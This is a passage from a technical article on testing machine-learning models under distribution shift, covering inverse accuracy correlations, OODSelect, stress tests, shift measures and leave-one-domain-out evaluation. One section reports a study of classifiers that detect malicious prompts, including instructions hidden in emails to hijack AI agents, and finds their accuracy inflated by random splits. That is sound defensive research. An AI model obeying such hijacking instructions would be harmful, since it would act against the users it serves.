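h is the feature vector of image x, and g_i(h) is the score of layer i's predicted class. The gradient ∇g_i(h) shows how much that score would change with each feature. If two layers depend on the same features in the same direction, the product of their gradients is large and the loss goes up. Training therefore pushes the 24 layers to rely on different features. With the resulting 24,000 classifiers, the inverse pattern became clear for several networks. Accuracy in the new hospital rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. For other networks the pattern stayed unclear, because even this method left large gaps in the range.

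Teney and colleagues call this cause misspecification, because the wrong model scores better on the training objective than the right one. They prove that adding an unstable feature to a linear regression lowers ID error, and that it raises OOD error if the feature's reliability changes enough. Suppose the quantity to predict, y, has mean 0 and variance 1, and a feature equals y plus noise. The noise has variance 0.25 in the training domain and 4 in the new one. The best rule in the training domain is to predict 0.8 times the feature. This rule has a mean squared error of 0.2 in the training domain and 2.6 in the new one, while always predicting 0 has an error of 1 in both.

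Earlier studies had rarely reported such patterns. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many image models on many datasets and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues attribute this to a biased sample of models. To show the effect, they took their own 1,000 classifiers, kept only those with ten passes of training, and put all ten networks on one plot. The falling patterns disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar ID accuracy and varied OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had found on this dataset. Adding more architectures may not help, because different architectures often learn to use similar features. Keeping only the models with the highest ID accuracy makes the problem worse, because it removes the models that would reveal a trade-off.

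Teney and colleagues also examined five further datasets, this time with common training methods and without the similarity penalty. They report inverse patterns on four, but of very different strength:

- The trade-off was clear when a model sorted the abstracts of research papers from a later period by subject.
- It was also clear on Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird pictures, but the designers had deliberately reversed the association between birds and backgrounds.
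- On a set of toxic internet comments, it was more pronounced in fine-tuned language models than in linear layers on fixed features, where it was minimal.
- On yearbook portraits, OOD accuracy mostly rose with ID accuracy, with a small trade-off among the best models.

The fifth dataset, on hospital readmissions, showed a mostly positive relationship.

These experiments show that inverse correlations occur in real data, but not how often, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't show that tumour detection requires giving up ID accuracy to gain OOD accuracy. The trade-off is among classifiers that one kind of training can produce from one kind of network, and methods that build in extra knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the Camelyon17 experiment.

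### Memorising wrong labels

A large network can fit its training data perfectly, including mislabeled examples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* explains how this can make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. The explanation depends on nuisance features, which are properties of the input unrelated to the correct label.

Suppose someone has labelled a tumour image as healthy. The features that show the tumour all indicate the correct label, so a network can reproduce the wrong one only by using something else, such as a speck of dust on the slide. Each wrong label makes the network rely on more of these irrelevant cues. On new images from the same hospital, their effects are small and mostly cancel out. If a new hospital's slides differ in many of these cues at once, the effects can add up and change the network's diagnosis.

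More data can then raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. The network learns the real signs of a tumour better, but it also has more wrong labels to memorise, so it relies on more nuisance features. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more training data moved models up the line, improving both ID and OOD accuracy.

The paper's lower bound makes this precise for a linear classifier, in a setting where the shift moves only the nuisance features. It holds under three conditions:

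- The classifier gives every nuisance feature it uses a weight between τ and M in size.
- The shift pushes these features against the classifier's weights, by at least γ on average.
- The classifier's scores for positive inputs are at most C, which is small enough for the combined push to outweigh them.

If the classifier uses k nuisance features and σ measures the random variation in the shift, then the shift turns a positive classification into a negative one with probability at least

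1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

The more nuisance features the classifier uses, the more likely it is to make errors after the shift. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the minimum probability is 12% for 25 nuisance features and 99.97% for 100. This form of the bound covers only one class, because a shift that pushes positive cases towards the decision boundary pushes negative cases away from it.

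The second condition is the most demanding. In one simulation, the researchers used one informative feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They then shifted the nuisance features in the direction opposite to the trained classifier's weights, which produced a strong negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. The correlation gradually became positive as they turned the shift away from that direction, and it was not negative when the shift was at right angles to the weights. A random shift, as in Miller and colleagues' derivation, would be nearly at right angles to the weights, so noisy labels are most dangerous when something systematic determines the shift's direction.

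In the image experiments, the unstable feature was the region of the world shown in satellite images. Region and label followed a fixed pairing in 90% of the training examples. The researchers corrupted training labels with probability 0.5 and fine-tuned about 400 networks. Among the networks that fitted the training data perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. This negative correlation required both noisy labels and a misleading region. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean but the region was still misleading, and close to zero when the labels were noisy but the region was uninformative.

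The negative correlation also appeared only when networks fitted every noisy label. Early stopping, stronger regularisation and narrower networks all left some noisy labels unfitted, and the correlation among those networks was positive, although weaker than with clean labels. The result was similar on Coloured MNIST, where networks trained to zero training error showed a positive correlation when the share of wrong labels was low and a negative one when it was high.

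A noise probability of 0.5 is far above what most developers would accept in a dataset, so the satellite experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is. It does suggest a warning sign that is easy to check. If a model reaches 100% training accuracy on labels its developers know to be unreliable, its ID accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy elsewhere.

### Averages that hide a reversal

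A positive correlation across a new domain as a whole can also hide a negative one in part of it. For example, a new domain might contain 800 ordinary images and 200 on which an unstable feature misleads models. A model with 80% ID accuracy gets 70% of the ordinary images right and 60% of the misleading ones, or 68% overall. A model with 90% ID accuracy gets 85% and 40%, or 76% overall. The second model looks better overall, although it is much worse on the misleading images.

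If the tester knows which images belong to the second group, separate scores reveal the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect for cases in which nobody has identified the group. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
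2. Run every model on every labelled example from the new domain, and record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give every example a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
4. Calculate each model's weighted accuracy in the new domain, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σs_j)², with both accuracies in probits. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and in practice most weights end up near 0 or 1.
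5. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final measurement. They repeated this for many subset sizes and treated a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest subset they list for each dataset. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how well the models fit a straight line, and the rank correlation uses only their order:

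| New domain | Examples | Largest subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments, other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Object photographs, other collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
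| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife, new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues found strong positive correlations for Camelyon17 as a whole, whereas Teney and colleagues found falling patterns, perhaps because they compared different kinds of models. Salaudeen and colleagues used 944 models of many architectures, which can differ greatly in overall quality, while Teney and colleagues compared final layers on top of the same features.

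The rank correlations weaken two of the seven results. For hospital 5 and the sketches, the ordinary correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models produced the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with either measure, which is true for the chest X-rays and the toxic comments but not for these two subsets. They do warn that the sketch subset may be too small to be informative.

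The percentages also need careful reading. An example that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, contributes equally to every model's accuracy, so it hardly affects the correlation. A subset of 55,000 X-rays may therefore contain a smaller group on which better models do worse, plus many images that make no difference. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the conference abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, and in the longer version that it often is. The results better support the more cautious "can be".

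### Could the search create the effect?

A search through thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance. If the models' errors were random, the more accurate models would happen to misclassify some images, and OODSelect would pick those images. The fifth step guards against this, because chance errors by one set of models would not recur in another. Salaudeen and colleagues also made the test stricter by keeping each family of architectures entirely within one set, so that a subset selected using ResNets, for example, also had to show the negative correlation for vision transformers. For the chest X-rays, the correlation changed in strength but remained negative.

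They also compared the selected examples with random ones and with the examples that models most often got wrong. On subsets of 1,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.93 for OODSelect, 0.66 for random selection and 0.00 for the hardest images. The last figure is probably zero because nearly all models fail on the hardest images, which leaves no differences to correlate. OODSelect instead searches for examples that good models get wrong more often than bad ones do.

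The separation is sometimes less clear. Among the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44. For 2,500 images from hospital 5, the hardest images had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with +0.26 for OODSelect's selection. In both cases, selecting the images most often misclassified also uncovered a reversal, and for hospital 5 the reversal was more consistent than OODSelect's.

Wrong labels in the test data are another possible explanation. If an X-ray of a healthy patient is labeled as diseased, a better model is more likely to answer correctly and be marked wrong. Such images are not necessarily among the hardest, since weaker models may agree with the wrong label. The controls with new models and random subsets would not detect this, because every model is scored against the same wrong labels. Experts would have to check the labels of the selected images.

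Recognisable content in the subsets would be evidence against both chance and labelling errors. In the wildlife data, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight. In the chest X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. Images without any finding made up 39% of the selected images and 38% of the full set, so the reversal did not come from selecting mainly one class. The search also tended to choose the same images at different subset sizes.

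Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to pick the images that looked most unlike the training data, but these did not reproduce the negative correlations. Looking unusual is evidently not enough; the features that help on the training data must mislead on the image. Vision-language models not trained specifically on the ID data also showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. This fits the idea that the reversal comes from associations in the ID data, although some of these models may have seen the public datasets before.

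The search held out models but not images, so it shows that new models repeat the reversal on the same X-rays, but not that the reversal would recur on next year's X-rays from the same hospital. That test would require a description of the subset that also applies to new images. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to generate such descriptions automatically, with inconsistent results. For example, "x-ray or radiographic" was one of the suggestions for the collection of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

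## Choosing which shifts a test should contain

OODSelect can find failures only in data that someone has already collected and labelled, so an evaluator first has to decide what to collect. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) notes that estimating a model's performance on new data is ill-posed if there are no limits on how those data can differ from the training data. The evaluator therefore has to specify the target distribution, or set of distributions, on which they want to know the model's error.

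### From an intended use to a target distribution

To sample test cases, you need a description of the model's use that says whose cases it will be applied to, who records them and how, and what happens after the prediction. "The model helps doctors find skin cancer" is too vague. A usable description would be "Nurses at a district hospital will photograph every new patient's skin complaint next year, and the model's predictions will determine who sees a specialist first." This makes it fairly clear which photographs belong in the test.

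The next step is to compare this description with the training data. Most differences fall under five headings:

- Population: the patients' ages and skin types, and how common the disease is among them.
- Instruments: the camera, scanner or software that produces the input.
- Behaviour: what people do around the model, such as how they take the photographs.
- Policy: the rules that decide who gets an examination and whose outcome enters the records.
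- Time: usually a mixture of the other four, since a date doesn't alter an image by itself.

Faults in data processing can look like any of these shifts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates these faults from changes in the population because either can cause the same shift in the recorded data.

The label must mean the same thing in both domains, or the task itself has changed. If the old hospital recorded "cancer on biopsy" and the new one records "needs a specialist", a drop in accuracy would reflect both the model's errors and the change in the label's meaning. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li et al., 2021) states the requirement in terms of the features that determine the label, which must occur in both domains and be stable between them. P(Y|X) as a whole may still change, as it does in Coloured MNIST.

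### Average or worst case

When the target contains several domains, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine them. With R_d for the risk in domain d and q_d for its share of future cases, the two usual choices are

R_average = Σ q_d R_d and R_worst = max_d R_d

Suppose one model has an error rate of 5% in four hospitals and 30% in a fifth, while another has 12% in all five. If the hospitals are equally large, the first model has the lower average error (10% against 12%), but the second has the lower worst-case error (12% against 30%).

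The average predicts the overall number of mistakes, but the evaluator must be able to justify the share given to each domain. The worst case makes more sense when nobody knows the shares, or when good results in four hospitals can't make up for poor results in the fifth. The worst case depends heavily on which domains are included, since adding a sixth hospital can raise the worst error but never lower it. Small samples also make the worst case look worse than it is. If accuracy is really 85% in all five hospitals and each supplies 400 test images, the lowest of the five observed accuracies will be about 83% on average.

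### A skin-cancer model moves to another hospital

D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, and the ink was visible in the photographs. Such a model would perform poorly at the district hospital, where photographs are given to it before a doctor has marked the lesion.

Suppose that 20% of the lesions photographed at the original hospital are cancers. Ink surrounds 80% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless lesions. The model flags every lesion with ink, and among those without ink, it flags 60% of the cancers and 5% of the harmless lesions. At the district hospital, which sees every skin complaint, only 2% of the lesions are cancers.

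| | Original hospital | Same lesions without ink | District hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions that are cancer | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Cancers the model detects | 92% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmless lesions it clears | 85.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Flagged lesions that are cancer | 61% | 75% | 20% |

Accuracy rises by 7.5 points, but the share of cancers the model misses rises from 8% to 40%. If a test at the district hospital reported only accuracy, the move would look like a success. The evaluator therefore has to choose the measure together with the distribution, and here the share of cancers detected matters most.

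Past decisions about whom to biopsy cause a less visible problem. Doctors at the original hospital ordered biopsies mainly for lesions that looked suspicious, so lesions that looked harmless rarely have a confirmed diagnosis. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study this problem when the patient population also changes. In experiments on a database of intensive-care records, their estimate followed the true error in the new setting more closely than estimates from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. They assume that past decisions depended only on features in the records, which would be false if doctors also went by how a lesion felt and didn't write it down.

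The evaluator can now list the anticipated shifts. The model in this example also uses the patient's age.

| Anticipated shift | Variable it changes | Test data that would represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Population: fewer patients have cancer | Share of positive labels | Consecutive patients at the district hospital, with enough extra cancers to measure detection |
| Population: more patients have dark skin | Skin type | Lesions with confirmed diagnoses for each skin type, scored separately |
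| Instruments: a different camera | Colour and sharpness | The same lesions photographed with both cameras |
| Behaviour: no ink before the photograph | Presence of ink, and its link to the diagnosis | The same lesions before and after marking |
| Policy: the model sees lesions that doctors would not have biopsied | Which lesions have a known diagnosis | Biopsy or long follow-up for a random sample of harmless-looking lesions |
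| Time: gradual change before and during use | Any of the above | The most recent year, kept out of training |
| Data fault: some ages go missing | The recorded age, while the patients stay the same | Labelled records with ages deleted in the same pattern |

One sample of consecutive patients from the district hospital would contain nearly all these shifts at once, in realistic proportions. It would give the best estimate of the error there, but the separate tests point to the cause. They also need fewer patients. About 2% of the hospital's patients have cancer, so a consecutive sample would need 5,000 patients to include 100 cancers.

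### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe such tests as checks on a contract, which is an explicit, falsifiable statement of how the model should behave, such as "Ink around a lesion does not alter the diagnosis." They distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive tests, which show quite different aspects of the ink problem.

A stratified test divides an existing test set by some feature and compares the scores. In the example, the model detects all cancers in photographs with ink but only 60% of the others, which shows up only when the test set is split by both ink and diagnosis. A split by ink alone gives an accuracy of 67% with ink and 93% without, which makes the model look well suited to a hospital that uses no ink. Stratified tests need no new photographs, but they cover only groups that someone has recorded and that already occur in the data. If doctors had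 marked every cancer, the test could not measure how well the model detects unmarked ones.

An evaluator builds a shifted test by drawing examples from a new distribution. The evaluator can transform every input and keep its label, for instance by adding noise to images, or change how the data are produced, with a different instrument or collection procedure. The result is the model's average performance under conditions absent from the original test set. That average can conceal opposite changes, as when accuracy at the original hospital rises only from 86.8% to 88.0% without ink.

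A contrastive test compares the model's outputs on matched versions of the same case, such as one lesion before and after it is marked with ink. Here, removing the ink changes 14% of diagnoses. The model goes from right to wrong on 6.4% of lesions and from wrong to right on 7.6%, so overall accuracy hardly changes. If the change should never affect the answer, the test needs no labels, because any disagreement within a pair is a failure. However, a contrastive test can't estimate the error rate in use, because the pairs don't show how often the change occurs there. The two versions must also differ only in the intended way. Erasing ink with editing software, for example, might leave smears that also affect the model.

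### How far from the training data

The hospital table contains only shifts that the evaluator expects to happen, but there is also an argument for testing much further from the training data. Suppose a model has to describe what a program will do, given its code, and is trained on Python and C++. It could do well on new Python programs by exploiting habits of Python programmers. Those habits would hardly help it on Java, so a good result on Java is much stronger evidence that it has learned the task. On this view, the test should be as far from the training data as possible while staying within the task.

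The developer decides which inputs the task covers. If customers will only submit Python, Java is outside the task, and a better test is Python written in an unfamiliar style and for unfamiliar purposes. Shifts smaller than a new language can also reduce performance. *CodeS+*, which includes shifts in program complexity, found that pretrained code models perform significantly worse under distribution shift.

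An unrealistically severe test does not estimate a model's error rate in use. If 2% of users' programs are in Java, and the model fails on 40% of those and 5% of the rest, its error rate in use is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%, whereas a test containing only Java programs would give 40%.

In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) show how much a test result can depend on the evaluator's choice of shift. They trained six networks to classify celebrity portraits as male or female, and treated hair colour as irrelevant. When the networks trained on black and blond hair and the test contained other colours, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the correlation changed in the test, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. This is well below the 50% expected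 from guessing, so the networks had evidently learned to use hair colour. The second test is useful for detecting this reliance, but its result does not predict accuracy in any real population, because hair colour and gender are never so closely linked there.

When a test is built by searching for hard cases, the size of a model's losses means little for any particular use, because the search selects for large losses. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built severe tests from 40 tabular datasets by cutting connected regions out of the middle of the data and using them as the test set. An evolutionary algorithm moved the cuts to make the tests progressively harder. A model built from smooth curves then lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees (p = 0.006). This is evidence of how the two kinds of model cope with gaps in the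 training data.

The reply is right about estimating error, but it doesn't refute the argument that distant tests show what a model has learned. An evaluator who wants to know both needs two test sets and should report their scores separately, because a combined score would depend on the share of hard examples. The evaluator should also hold back the distant set during development, because success on Java is unsurprising once developers have tuned a model on it.

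### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The two portrait tests differ in kind as well as severity. One contained hair colours that never occurred in training, and the other contained familiar colours with a new relation to the label. Ye and colleagues call these diversity shift and correlation shift, and define a measure for each. Let z be the features that do not determine the label, and let p describe the training domain and q the new one. S is the set of values of z that occur in only one of the two domains, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Then

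D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. The square root in the formula for correlation shift gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain. If 40% of the district hospital's photographs come from a camera that never occurs in training, and the rest from the old camera, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. In Coloured MNIST, half the digits are red and half green in every domain, so the diversity shift is 0. For either colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.75 between training and test, so the correlation shift is ½ × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75.

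With real images, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues let a network find them:

1. Take samples of equal size from the two domains, and balance the classes so that label shift cannot interfere.
2. Train a network to guess which domain each example comes from. The first part of the network condenses the input into eight features, and the second part sees these features and the correct label.
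3. Estimate the density of the features in each domain by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up.
4. Draw 10,000 points from the combined density. Where one domain's density is practically zero, the difference counts towards diversity shift. Where both are clearly above zero, the difference in labels counts towards correlation shift.

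The network needs the label in step 2 because colour alone does not indicate the domain in Coloured MNIST. Colour is informative when combined with the label, since red low digits are common in one domain and rare in the other. For the same reason, measures that compare only the inputs can miss a correlation shift entirely. In one check, the researchers changed how often colour matched the label by 80, 60, 40 and 20 points. The formula gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, and the network's estimates were somewhat low but in the right order, at 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance between samples, stayed at 0.01 or below throughout.

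The researchers have since revised the correlation formula and the estimation. The code repository for *OoD-Bench* lists these newer values:

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.66 | 0.08 |
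| DomainNet | Style of picture | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| NICO | Link between object and surroundings | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Coloured MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Most of these datasets contain almost only one kind of shift, so a method that succeeds on one may not succeed on another. Ye and colleagues compared 15 special training methods with ordinary training on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. Three methods did better than ordinary training on the first group and two on the second, but none did on both. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between the training domains, reached 56.3% accuracy on Coloured MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. On Terra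 Incognita, it reached 40.7%, slightly below the 42.6% for ordinary training.

The likely reason is that each method relies on a particular clue. In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule's accuracy differs between the two training domains and the shape rule's does not, so a penalty on differences between domains favours shape. Equal losses at the old wildlife cameras are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle backgrounds that only a new camera shows. Methods that align the features of different domains can help with new styles but overlook the labels. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) gives this as the reason CORAL, one such method, fails on Coloured MNIST. That can't be the whole explanation, because another alignment method reached 50.7% there. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, adds that methods based on an assumed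 causal structure can do worse than methods that merely match statistics if that structure is wrong.

Coloured MNIST may also be unusually easy to repair. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), methods that use known groups work better when the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does, than when the changes are subtle and spread over many features. Indeed, no method beat ordinary training by a large margin on CelebA or NICO.

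The comparison has weaknesses. On each dataset, a method gained or lost a point if its accuracy differed from that of ordinary training by more than ordinary training's standard error. On PACS that error rounds to 0.0, so CORAL gained a point for a lead of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also used labels from the test domain to choose each method's settings for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, but not for the datasets with mainly diversity shift. Office-Home, which they counted as a diversity dataset, has equal amounts of both shifts in the revised estimates.

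The correlation shift measured for ImageNet-V2 changed most. It was originally 0.49, and Ye and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why classifiers do worse on that dataset. However, ten images per class are too few for a reliable estimate. After the researchers merged the classes into 400 larger ones and applied the new formula, the value was 0.06.

Ye and colleagues stress that neither measure indicates how hard a dataset is. Ordinary training reached 94.7% accuracy on Camelyon17, which has a diversity shift near 1, and 63.3% on Office-Home, which has hardly any diversity shift (although Office-Home has 65 classes and Camelyon17 has two). The original formulas also ignore some shifts that matter. If patients with dark skin make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the new hospital's patients, and the same features indicate cancer equally well in both places, both measures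 are zero. A model that performs poorly on dark skin would still make many more errors at the new hospital.

The distinction is most useful to an evaluator for checking whether a collection of tests is one-sided. Yu and colleagues see a related gap in tabular data, where most datasets do not separate a change in P(X) from a change in P(Y|X). They cite one exception, WHYSHIFT, a benchmark of 22 settings with defined shift patterns.

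### Shifts that nobody anticipated

A test covers an unanticipated shift only if the test data happen to contain it. A hospital that had tested its pneumonia model on every scanner and age group in 2019 would still have had no images of COVID-19.

Data from real domains offer some protection against overlooked shifts, because they contain differences that nobody thought to list. The evaluator can add one or two arbitrarily chosen hospitals and hold back their data until the end. Benchmarks such as WILDS rely on this natural variation. However, data from a new hospital can only contain differences that already exist somewhere.

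Another precaution is to use the model only under the conditions in the test and send unfamiliar cases to a person, which requires a way to recognise them. *CodeS+* found that detectors developed in other fields, such as computer vision, do not generalise to program code. Salaudeen and colleagues' results suggest a further difficulty, since the X-rays and photographs on which better models did worse were not the ones that looked most unusual.

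After release, the evaluator can watch for changes and test the model again. Correct labels often arrive late or never, so many organisations monitor only the inputs. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing a change in the inputs in older, labelled data and measuring its effect on the model there. Suppose that 30% of patients' ages go missing. If the cause is a software fault, the evaluator can delete ages from the old records in the same pattern. If the hospital has also begun to treat different patients, the evaluator needs to change the mix of patients in the old records too. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. The approach works only for changes visible in the recorded data. A new disease that looks like an old one on an X-ray would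 go unnoticed until someone collected new diagnoses.

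## Holding out whole domains

An evaluator who has labelled data from several hospitals can let some of them stand in for the hospitals where doctors will use the model later. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group the examples by source, such as hospital, camera, country or dataset.
2. Remove one group completely, train a model on the others, and measure its accuracy on the removed group.
3. Do the same for every other group, and report each result as well as the average.

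Holding out one whole domain at a time is called leave-one-domain-out testing, or leave-one-dataset-out when the groups are datasets. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a paper on how AI systems select software tools, applies it to 49 groups of tools. Each group is the test set once, while the other 48 supply all the data for training and tuning. Every group counts equally in the average, whatever its size.

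Holding out each group in turn produces a separate model for each one, so the average error measures the training method rather than any single model. Developers usually train the final model on all the groups, which leaves none for testing it. Its error in a new domain is probably slightly lower than the average, because it has learned from one more domain than any of the tested models.

### What a random split leaks

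A random split puts some of each source's examples in the training set and some in the test set, so a model can score well by recognising the source. For example, Koh and colleagues point out that each wildlife camera repeatedly photographs the same background and the same animals keep returning to it, so every camera has its own mix of species. If 90% of the pictures from one waterhole show impala, a network that recognises the waterhole can predict "impala" for all of them with 90% accuracy. That works on a random test set but not at a new camera. The cameras also take pictures in bursts, so a random split can put nearly identical pictures into both sets.

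The same problem affects classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. He measured AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which holds out each random fifth of the data in turn, and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out.

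The datasets' official test sets did not reveal the problem either. They gave an AUC of 0.997 because their prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Those sources are easy to tell apart. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same activations, and with 96.6% accuracy from a version that breaks the activations into simpler features. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. By the paper's figures, a rule that always gave the more common answer for a prompt's dataset would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly.

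The AUC gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points on individual datasets, and the size of the drop was hard to predict. When the held-out dataset was a collection of attacks on AI agents, the classifier for one language model detected 98.9% of the attacks and the classifier for another detected none.

Part of the AUC gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. AUC can't be computed on a dataset of only malicious prompts, so Fomin pooled the outputs of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets, which needs no pooling, also fell, in the worst case from 94.5% to 69.1%. The cause of the gap is less certain. Deleting 14 features that were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data changed the AUC by just 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these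 shortcuts explain the gap.

Holding out a dataset removes only the clues unique to it from training. If two datasets were built the same way, a model trained on one can still learn clues to the answers in the other. Holding out one dataset also won't expose a misleading feature that all of them share.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Detectors of AI-written text have a similar gap, and the choice of measure can hide most of it. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard 2019 language model, on human and machine texts from ten domains, including restaurant reviews and news. Its AUC was 0.982 on ordinary test data. When each domain was held out in turn, the average AUC was 0.934, which still looks respectable.

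However, at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of human texts, the detector caught 58.8% of machine texts, down from 80.1%, and 27.4% in the worst domain. It also rated 60.4% of the human texts from held-out domains at least 95% likely to be machine-written. The AUC could stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores, and most machine texts scored even closer to 100%.

Even the 58.8% is optimistic for most uses, because finding the threshold that flags 1% of human texts in a new domain requires texts from that domain that are known to be human. With the usual threshold of 50%, the detector would wrongly flag at least 60% of the human texts. To estimate performance in use, an evaluator should therefore set the threshold on the training domains before looking at the held-out one.

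Moving to a different benchmark, which changes both the topics and the text generators, reduced detection more. A detector trained on academic peer reviews found 99.9% of the machine texts in its own benchmark but 3.4% in the ten-domain collection, again with 1% of human texts flagged. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but detection on a new benchmark was still far below its usual level.

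### How WILDS chose its splits

The held-out group should match what will be new when people use the model. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues hold out cameras to test a wildlife model that ecologists will use with new cameras, and hold out countries to test a model that estimates poverty in countries without surveys. A separate satellite image dataset combines shifts across time and region by using test images from later years and scoring the model on its worst region.

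For the wildlife data, they divided 323 cameras at random into 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing, and kept each burst of pictures together. To measure in-distribution performance, they also set aside pictures that the training cameras took on other days. The main score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all species. A species' F1 is high only if the model finds most pictures of that species and is usually right when it names that species. A standard network scored 47.0 on the set-aside pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new cameras.

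Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the pictures contain no animal, and a few species make up much of the rest, so a model can fail on rare animals without losing much accuracy. Macro F1 gives a rare species as much weight as a common one, which suits a conservation project. But it is less stable, because a rare species may occur at the test cameras but not the validation cameras, or vice versa.

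Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital in Camelyon17, a dataset of tumour images from five hospitals, because its images looked the most distinctive. They trained on three of the other hospitals and used the fourth for validation. Accuracy was 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Because the test hospital was deliberately unusual, its result is probably too pessimistic for an average hospital, whereas results from randomly chosen cameras support an estimate for similar cameras in general.

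Koh and colleagues also limited WILDS to datasets on which the shift substantially reduced performance. They left out several others, including restaurant reviews from new users and driving scenes from new locations, because accuracy fell only modestly or not at all. The typical drop in WILDS is therefore larger than one should expect from a typical change of domain.

### A harmful shift or a harder domain?

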